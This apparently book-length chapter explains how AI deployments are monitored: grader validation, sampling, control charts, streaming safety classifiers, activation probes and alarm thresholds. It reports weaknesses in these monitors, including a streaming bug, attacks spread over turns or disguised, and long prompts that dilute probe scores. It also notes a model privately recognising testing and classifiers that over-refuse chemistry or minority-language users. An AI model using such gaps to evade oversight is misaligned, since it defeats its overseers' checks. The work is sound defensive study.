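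No formula can correct the estimate if the automated check flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in it. By the rule of three, the check's sensitivity is probably below about 13%. When the flagged rate is zero, the correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

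The grader had flagged many of these problems, recording a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring sheet had only three headings (the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check then ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The conversations came from a test program that favoured difficult situations, so the figures don't describe the shop's real customers. But any monitoring system could have a pass-or-fail check that ignores the grader's scores, and its operators could then mistake a dashboard showing zero failures for evidence that the agent was working well.

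### Reading more where failures are likely

A grader or classifier is more useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of traffic. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and find 100 bad ones, or 10%. They also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find one. To get the overall rate, they weight each group by its share of traffic:

$$0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 = 0.0011$$

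The total is about 0.11%. Without the weights, 101 bad conversations out of 11,000 would give 0.92%, more than eight times as high. A uniform sample of 11,000 would have contained about 12 bad conversations. That count is compatible with any rate from about 0.06% to 0.19%, and engineers would have far fewer examples to study.

The estimate is least certain for the unflagged group, where the reviewer found only one failure. One failure in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Even if the flagged group's rate is exactly right, the total could be as low as 0.10% or as high as 0.155%. This range matters more for judging the classifier. The best guess is that it misses 9% of bad conversations, but it could be missing almost none or more than a third. If the reviewer had overlooked that one conversation, the classifier would have appeared to miss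 nothing.

To narrow the range, reviewers have to read more unflagged conversations. If they read 100,000 and found ten failures, the unflagged group would add between 0.005% and 0.018% to the total failure rate.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method. Its software gives each post a chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. It then divides each result by that chance, so a post that was 20 times as likely to enter the sample counts for a twentieth as much. In a year of daily use, this raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with selecting by views alone. The engineers also found in simulations that relying too heavily on the risk score made the estimate less precise. Raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because the few low-risk posts that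 still entered the sample had very large weights and strongly affected the estimate.

Researchers can apply the same principle to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts draw a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method uses a second, less safe model to write the replies, because that model gives harmful ones more often. It then weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one.

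### Checking a grader against people

Before a company relies on a grader, people label some of the same conversations without seeing its answers. Simple agreement with those labels is a poor measure of the grader's accuracy. If one conversation in 1,000 is bad, a grader that labels every conversation safe matches the human labels 99.9% of the time. The company needs to measure sensitivity and specificity separately.

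Sensitivity is difficult to measure because a random sample contains few failures. A test set of 10,000 conversations might include only ten. Engineers can add bad conversations from complaints or old flags, but people or software have already caught those, so testing on them will probably overestimate the grader's sensitivity.

Graders can also fail in unexpected ways that become clear only when experts read their work. MATRI is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp in India. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the chatbot's answers to 781 real questions. An early version of the grader agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked the chatbot down for saying "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated Indian medical guidelines as errors. Agreement improved substantially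 after the researchers gave the grader the documents behind each answer and told it to judge against those instead of its own knowledge.

Three maternal-health experts then rated 59 informational answers, though not every expert rated every answer. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For medical correctness, kappa was 0.31 between the grader and the experts and 0.45 among the experts themselves. For communication quality, the figures were 0.045 and 0.14, so the experts hardly agreed with each other either. Most disagreements were small, about 0.3 of a point on a three-point scale. These results reasonably support using the grader to compare versions of the chatbot, but 59 answers are far too few to show how often the grader would miss a rare, dangerous answer.

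Human labelers also make mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the coffee shop's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They agreed on 72 conversations, and in seven of the eight disagreements one of them had missed a defect. Meta may have two people label the same item, with a third to break ties. Pinterest compares its grader with the majority vote of three human reviewers before it launches a new measure. After the launch, it keeps sending a random part of the daily sample to people, because the grader may not stay accurate.

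### Telling drift from noise

A measured failure rate moves every week even if nothing has changed. To decide which movements deserve an investigation, a company can use a control chart, a tool that Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. The company plots the rate each week and draws limits around the long-run average $\bar p$. For a weekly sample of $n$ conversations, the usual limits are

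$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

Suppose reviewers examine 50,000 conversations a week and find 50 failures on average. The usual limits on a control chart would be about 29 and 71 failures. A week with 62 failures is probably noise, but a week with 80 probably reflects a real change. Many charts also raise an alarm after a long run on one side of the average, such as eight weeks in a row. By chance alone, all eight weeks in a set would be above the average only about once in 256 sets.

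A modest change in the failure rate can take months to detect. If the true rate rose by a fifth, to 60 failures a week, the weekly count would exceed the upper limit only about one week in 14. With a sample ten times as large, the average would be 500 and the upper limit 567, so the same rise, to 600, would usually exceed the limit in the first week.

These limits account only for sampling error. Pinterest found that in many areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in what people were posting affected daily figures more than sampling did, so its engineers check their alert levels against past fluctuations. They average seven days at a time, and with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day they can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5%. When an alert goes off, they label the same posts again and send the most influential ones to experts before concluding that anything has changed.

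The chart doesn't show what caused a real change. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of medical conversations and 0.05% of others. If medical questions grow from 5% to 10% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by about half, from 0.10% to 0.145%, even though the chatbot answers each kind of question as well as before. Separate charts for medical and other conversations would both be flat. An overall average can also hide differences in failure rates between parts of one model's deployment.

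Sharma and colleagues examined user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. The AI's behaviour might have changed, but different people might also have started leaving feedback, and the researchers did not attribute the rise to any model.

The grader can change too, for example when its supplier updates the underlying model. To check, a company can rerun it on a fixed set of conversations that people have already labelled. If the results differ from before, at least part of the change in the estimated failure rate comes from the grader. When the chatbot gets a new model, the grader's old sensitivity and specificity remain valid only if it makes mistakes at the same rate on the new model's replies.

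### A weekly review without a rate

MATRI's team chose to use its weekly review to look for faults, without estimating how common they are. The live version of the chatbot launched in January 2026. Each week, the team filters the conversations, removes duplicates, and separates real questions from greetings and acknowledgements. Reviewers then look at four things:

- the form of each message, such as a complete question, a fragment or an answer to something the chatbot asked
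- its broad topic
- safety, including emergencies the chatbot may have missed and cases where it sent someone for urgent care unnecessarily
- technical faults, such as wrong calculations, forgotten context, poor document searches and slow replies

They record recurring patterns with examples and recommend changes to the system.

Jha and colleagues don't treat the results as a safety rate for two reasons. They changed the procedure as they found new kinds of failure, so a rise in one category might only mean that reviewers had started looking for it. The risk labels were also working judgments that clinicians had not confirmed. Removing duplicates changes the mix of questions too, since a question that 200 women asked may count only once. The review can still find a dangerous fault in time to fix it, which is its purpose. Estimating a rate would require a random sample, fixed definitions and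 clinicians to check the labels.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI published the best-known figures of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. They measure how often users show signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT responds badly.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
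| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.07% is around 560,000 people and 0.15% is around 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not show how many such messages a person sends.

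To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matching conversations in real traffic. It said the results of this initial analysis might change materially as its methods improved. It also acknowledged that catching a useful share of the real cases meant accepting some false alarms.

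Those false alarms could substantially inflate the estimates. In mid-2025, users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 20 per user per week. If a system wrongly flagged one safe message in 100,000, and the errors were spread evenly, it would wrongly flag about 0.02% of users each week, more than a quarter of the 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania. Missed cases, especially among people who hide what they are thinking, would make the estimates too low. The announcement gives no sample size, error rates or confidence intervals for the estimates, so an outsider can't tell which effect is larger. Such omissions are common. According to Rao and colleagues, one participant at a NIST workshop said that measuring uncertainty in monitoring was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

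OpenAI also estimated that recent updates had cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. It didn't give the rate before or after, so the reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remained. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, its automated grader found that 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standard, up from 77%. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% that failed isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. The standard is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

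OpenAI has released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. A prevalence figure can't reveal the failure in that headline. A parent may receive no alert because the system never detected the danger, or because it detected the danger and sent nothing. Finding out which requires starting from known cases and tracing what the system did with each.

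## Classifiers that check an answer while it is being generated

A grader that checks stored conversations finds a bad reply hours or days after the user has read it. To stop the reply from doing harm, a company needs a classifier that runs during the conversation and a point at which the product can act on the classifier's score.

### Where a control can act

There are four such points:

- On the input, before the model starts. Blocking here is quick, but the control has to judge a question without knowing how the model would answer it. Many alarming questions would have received a harmless answer or a refusal.
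- During generation. The control scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.
- Before delivery. The control waits for the finished reply, which gives it the most evidence, but the user waits too.
- After delivery. The company can delete the message, warn the user, restrict the account or reverse a payment, but the user has already read the reply.

An agent's tool call has no effect until the tool runs. When the shop's assistant requests a €64 refund, the shop can hold the request while a classifier checks it, before the payment software receives it and any money moves. This allows much more time than ordinary conversation does, because a customer who expects a refund to take days won't notice a second's delay.

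Most chatbots stream their replies, showing each word as the model produces it. At 50 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes eight seconds to write. If the product checked only finished replies, the user would wait those eight seconds, plus the time the check took, before seeing any text. With streaming, the first words can appear almost at once, but a classifier that scores every token has about 20 milliseconds for each. It also has to judge the beginning of a reply without knowing the end.

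A classifier can stop an answer partway through only if the surrounding software reacts immediately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. During a public test, the classifier flagged the replies to one participant, but a software fault let text continue for up to 128 tokens afterwards, so the participant seemed to have defeated the safeguard completely.

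Speech is harder to check than text at the start of a reply. People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, so a long silence sounds like a fault, and a product can't delete a word that the user has heard. After the first sentence, speech can leave more time for checking than text does, because a voice speaks two or three words a second while the model may write 50 tokens a second. If the system writes text and then voices it, as the first version of Fortnite's AI characters did, a classifier can check the second sentence while the first is playing. If the model produces sound directly, another program must transcribe it before a text classifier can check it, which takes more time.

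### Judging the question and the answer together

A classifier that reads only a chatbot's reply can't tell whether "Yes, twice as much is fine" is harmless advice about sugar in a cake or potentially fatal advice about a painkiller. People who want forbidden information can exploit this limitation.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safeguard had this weakness. It used two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the model's reply. Both were language models that researchers had fine-tuned on artificial examples. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the system should allow (explaining high-school chemistry) and what it should block (purifying restricted chemicals). They then had another model write example questions and answers for each entry. After every token, the reply classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful.

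*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first scores the user's message alone, then reads the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes them, together with everything that came before. Attacks by paid testers exposed fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with the older design. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read every reply.

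### Passing only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

Almost all conversations are harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every one is wasteful. In a cascade, a classifier that uses less compute checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because escalating a request doesn't mean refusing it.

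In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If one run of the second stage costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

The first stage accounts for $0.333/0.433$, or 77%, of the total compute. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but updating the larger model and the software around it alone gave a threefold reduction.

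If the first stage of a cascade misses a harmful exchange, the second stage never checks it. If the cheap first classifier escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the expensive second one catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their test data. The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so a better second stage could save little more, and they looked for a cheaper way to screen every exchange.

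### Reading the model's own activations

While a language model reads and writes, it computes thousands of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers, called activations, contain information about what the text means, and the model normally discards them. A probe reuses them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results:

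$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. A higher score $z_t$ means the text looks more harmful.

Running a probe takes very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

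Single tokens can mislead a probe. Suppose a user asks which houseplants are poisonous to cats, and the word "poisonous" scores 8 while the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. A probe that reacted to the highest score would refuse the question. The researchers instead trained theirs on the average of the last 16 scores:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

In this example the average is about −1.4, so the answer continues. If the text really turned harmful and every new token scored 3, the average would rise above zero at the seventh token. Smoothing therefore delays detection slightly. The researchers also found that a window much longer than 16 made the probe worse.

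In live use, the system replaces this average with a running one, $\bar z_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\bar z_{t-1}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the newest token. The system then only has to store one number between tokens.

Training a probe to work mid-reply raises another difficulty. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so two conversations with the same innocent beginning can have opposite labels. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared beginning towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each token's error the weight

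$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe pays little penalty for a low score before the harm begins. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a large penalty. The probe performed best when the researchers used smoothing and weighting together.

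### The final system on live traffic

The final version uses the probe as its first stage. When the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. With an illustrative threshold of zero, the reply continues even though the probe flagged it. The combination worked better than either part alone, probably because the two tended to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers of different sizes made more similar mistakes, so combining them helped less.

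From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real exchanges without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges, so the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

The saving also follows from these figures: with a first stage that uses almost no computation, the average computation is about $0.055 \times 1 = 0.055$, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues measured the same eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation for traffic to the larger Claude Opus 4.

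| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight at that level of detail.

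The evidence for the drop in cost is much stronger than the evidence for the improvement in security. The final system had the lowest discovery rate, but one success is too few for a precise comparison. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 8 million attempts to 1 in 36,000, a range that includes the older design's rate of about 1 in 53,000. The researchers also changed some questions and rewards between tests. Paid testers may not match the most determined attackers. Experts working outside the reward programme found attacks that defeated the two-stage cascade across all the questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

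### Why the older system has two refusal rates

Cunningham and colleagues report the older generation's refusal rate as 0.38% in their introduction but 0.073% in their comparison of the four systems. The 0.38% figure comes from Sharma and colleagues (2025), who ran a classifier for chemical weapons on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The classifier increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

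The second number, 0.073%, comes from a version of the two-classifier design that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt. They trained it on rules covering all four kinds of weapon, used it to protect a different model, and set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. In its first week of deployment, it refused 0.073% of live queries.

The apparent improvement depends heavily on the baseline. A drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is an 87% reduction, the figure in Anthropic's public summary, while a drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is a reduction of about 32%. The second comparison is fairer because the same team built both systems and measured both on live traffic. It also shows that the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

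Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of queries that the system would wrongly refuse.

### Where probes fail

Anthropic's probe covered a narrow set of topics. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect a much broader category: any conversation in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on other data, including medical records and requests for harmful content. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

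At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be good enough to decide alone which requests to refuse. A cascade of the two did better than either alone using the same amount of compute. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probes would be used to the training data also noticeably improved them.

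Google found a different weakness while developing the probes that it now uses in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts because long ones made training 22 times as expensive. In testing, a simple probe missed 99% of very long prompts that contained a harmful request.

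The cause was averaging. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other tokens in a million-token prompt score −1, the overall average is still about −1. To fix this, the researchers calculated a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and used the highest of these averages. This probe missed 3% of the harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Another design that relied on the highest single scores missed none but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

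Anthropic's system escalates every exchange with a high probe score, while Google's cascade, described by Kramár and colleagues, accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. With 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. This approach saves more computing, but the probe's errors at very low or very high scores go uncorrected.

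Neither Google's probe nor Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably distinguished attack from defence. The probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a famous breach, and Flash flagged 14%. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had automatically disguised. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. Google's result suggests that probes are still far from safe against deliberate evasion, although its probe read only the prompts and Anthropic's also reads the replies.

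### Catching harm in long agent sessions

An agent may work for hours on a legitimate task and do something harmful for a few seconds. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the AI company Reflection AI to detect such moments. The probe carries information forward from earlier tokens, and the researchers trained it on labels for each request, action or explanation in a session. A comparable probe trained on one label per session was slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm, but much worse at locating the harm.

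With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful parts of new sessions. Kimi K3, a language model reading the same text, caught 72.7%. When the limit was lowered to 1%, the probe caught 65% and Kimi K3 caught 28%. The researchers had deliberately included difficult security work in these sessions. On 3,217 harmless sessions from real programmers, the 5% setting flagged only 0.56%.

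To prevent harm, an alarm also has to arrive in time. In 66% of 2,828 test sessions that contained something harmful, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful part. It came later in 28%, and 6% had no alarm. A late alarm can still stop further harm, but by then an agent may already have deleted files.

Alfano and colleagues also measured the delay when the server withholds each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a chip with the model, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the server produced 4.8% less text. Moving the probe to its own chip reduced that loss to 0.6%, but the system then needed five chips instead of four, so output per chip fell by about 20%. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a chatbot, but it is a noticeable part of the pause before a voice assistant replies.

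### Classifiers that a deployer can run

A deployer that rents a model through an API can't see the model's activations, so it can't add its own probe, but it can run a text classifier on incoming messages and outgoing replies. Meta's openly available Llama Guard, for instance, is a language model trained to check both against a safety policy. A deployer can also give written rules to a general-purpose open model and use it to score each message.

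Alfano and colleagues tested how well three open language models could separate 1,000 harmful cybersecurity questions from 750 harmless ones. On these single requests, all three did better than the specialised probe at low false alarm rates. The probe did better in long agent sessions, where calling another language model at every step is also slow and expensive.

A deployer that hosts an open model on its own servers has access to the activations and can use a probe. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its probe to vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running models, and McKenzie and colleagues released their code and training data. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because the same pattern of activations may mean something else in another model. A deployer that switches models therefore has to train a new probe. A text classifier keeps working after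 the switch, although its error rates may change.

### Turning internal activity into text

A probe can find only what its designers trained it to find, and it outputs a number without an explanation. Some newer tools translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy learns to describe activations in writing, and the second learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the activations.

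When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, some descriptions indicated that the model recognised it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. A monitor that read only the model's words would have missed this. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a plausible description can still be wrong about what the model was computing. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

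These tools are becoming more important because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to research with nearer-term uses in safety. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A written description of activations can be wrong, so it is better used as a reason to investigate than as the sole basis for blocking a reply.

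### Wrong refusals and gaps in coverage

A developer can easily block more attacks by also refusing more ordinary users. An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Most of the later work went into removing those refusals while keeping the protection.

A very low average refusal rate can still be a serious problem for some users. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry and all of a system's 0.05% refusals fell on it, the system would refuse one chemistry question in 20. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifier's extra refusals were more noticeable among chemistry questions. Kramár and colleagues accepted a similar imbalance when they chose their threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a harmless security question. That keeps Gemini usable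 for most people, but security professionals get more of the wrong refusals.

Each classifier also covers only the kinds of harm it was trained to detect. A classifier for weapons would not have stopped the Darth Vader character from swearing or the shop's assistant from promising a refund in three days. A company can train a classifier for each kind of harm, but the classifiers' mistakes add up. Ten classifiers that each wrongly refused a different 0.05% of traffic would together refuse 0.5%, or one exchange in 200.

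Classifiers usually work less well in languages with little training data. Anthropic translated some of its artificial examples to reduce this problem, but Cunningham and colleagues report one refusal rate for all languages together, which could hide differences between them. If 2% of traffic were in a language with a refusal rate of 1%, and the rate for everything else were 0.03%, the overall rate would be about 0.05%, even though speakers of that language would get refusals 33 times as often as everyone else. Smoothing may also work differently in less common languages, because many models split words in these languages into more tokens, so a 16-token window covers less of the sentence. To find such differences, a deployer needs harmful and harmless test conversations in each language it serves, labeled by people who speak it.

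## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

A classifier only produces a score. The company that runs it must decide how bad a score has to be before the product acts, and what the product should do then. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple rule for the first decision. As a reply is generated, a second model gives a score $s_t$ after each step $t$, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole turn. The score estimates the probability that the output is safe, so a low score is bad, unlike with the probes above. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold $\lambda$.

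Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a five-step reply scores 0.97, 0.94, 0.42, 0.88 and 0.91. The third score falls below the threshold and triggers the alarm. The higher scores that follow make no difference because the product has already acted.

Three figures describe such a monitor:

- The false alarm rate is the share of safe conversations in which the score falls below the threshold at any step.
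- Power is another name for sensitivity, here the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags.
- Detection delay is how far through an unsafe conversation the alarm comes, averaged over the ones the monitor catches. An alarm at step three of five is a delay of 0.6.

The false alarm rate has to be measured over the whole conversation because every check is another chance for a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if a check with a 5% false alarm rate runs ten times during each safe task, 40% of safe tasks will have at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. A company that measured only the rate per check would badly underestimate how many people it interrupts.

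### Choosing the threshold

To set $\lambda$, a company takes $n$ conversations that people have labelled safe and counts how many the monitor would flag at each possible threshold. A higher threshold catches more failures, so the company wants the highest one that keeps false alarms within a target $\varepsilon$. Schirmer and colleagues use a method called conformal risk control, which picks the largest $\lambda$ for which

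$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of the safe conversations flagged. With 499 safe conversations, $k$ of them flagged, and a target of 1%, this becomes

$$\frac{499}{500}\cdot\frac{k}{499} + \frac{1}{500} = \frac{k+1}{500} \le 0.01$$

so the monitor may flag at most four.

The extra 1 stands for the next safe conversation, which the company hasn't seen. If it comes from the same source as the other 499, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the ranking. The monitor flags the conversation only if that score is in the bottom five, which happens 1% of the time. With fewer than 99 safe conversations, no threshold meets a 1% target, because $1/(n+1)$ is more than 1%.

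This 1% is an average over all the sets of 499 conversations the company might have drawn. Any one set may be unusually tame and lead to a threshold that causes too many false alarms. When the company allows four flags, about 44% of possible sets give an actual false alarm rate above 1%.

A stricter method requires the true false alarm rate to stay within the target for, say, 95% of possible sets of safe conversations. The company replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence limit and picks the largest threshold that keeps this limit within the target. With the exact limit that Gao uses, the monitor can flag at most one of the 499 conversations instead of four. Its average false alarm rate falls to about 0.4%, but it misses more failures. This method needs at least 299 safe conversations to set a threshold for a 1% target. For a 0.05% target, it needs about 6,000, compared with 1,999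 for the averaging method.

Schirmer and colleagues also adapt the method to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. The company uses conversations labelled unsafe and picks the lowest threshold that misses few enough of them. A single threshold can't guarantee limits on both rates, and in the experiments a tight limit on missed detections led to many false alarms. For a rare harm, the company may not have enough unsafe examples to calibrate on.

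### Earlier alarms, and the quality of the score

Schirmer and colleagues compared their threshold with a more elaborate monitor called e-valuator, which uses a sequential test. After each step, e-valuator estimates how much more typical the scores so far are of failures than of successes:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}{p_{\text{safe}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}$$

The basic version raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$. For a 5% target ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), this happens when the scores are 20 times as typical of a failure as of a success.

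In the first experiment, two models wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them, and Mistral 7B solved 26%. Another model scored each step, and a solution counted as unsafe if its final answer was wrong. The simple threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than the sequential tests, and kept false alarms within the target. The basic sequential test caught the most wrong solutions when the false alarm target was strict, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded the target at both 5% and 10%.

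Earlier alarms would spare users part of a bad reply and save the computation needed to generate the rest. But average detection delay includes only the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches faults visible only near the end of a reply will have a longer average delay, even if it catches the others just as quickly.

The second experiment used conversations in which testers had tried to get harmful replies from a model. Meta's Llama Guard scored each turn, and power stayed below 80%. Power was close to 100% on another collection of harmful exchanges, scored by a small model trained to spot harm token by token. The simple threshold gave earlier alarms on both collections, but a version of the sequential test caught more of the harmful conversations scored by Llama Guard.

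The choice of score made more difference than the alarm rule. When the researchers replaced the mathematics scorer with Mistral's confidence in each word, which takes almost no computation, power at a 30% false alarm target fell from over 90% to about 50%. A 30% false alarm rate is far too high for most products.

A score can also rank conversations well overall and still be useless at a strict threshold. Gao tested probes on an AI agent that read material containing hidden malicious instructions. One probe scored a harmful attempt as more suspicious than a safe one 92% of the time. But with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. The scores of the most suspicious-looking safe attempts overlapped with those of the harmful ones, which an overall ranking figure does not show.

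### When the guarantee fails

Both methods assume that the calibration and live conversations are alike, as if a single pool had been randomly split in two. When they differ, false alarms can exceed the target. Gao set thresholds on 100 safe cases to keep false alarms below 10%, but when three monitors were run on new tasks, their false alarm rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%.

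A new use can have the same effect. If a shop calibrates its assistant's monitor on questions about lamps and then starts selling kitchen knives, the monitor may score ordinary questions about sharp blades as dangerous. False alarms can also cluster. At the 5% setting, one of Gao's monitors raised false alarms in 2.7% of all safe cases but in 14.3% of those set in the workplace chat program Slack.

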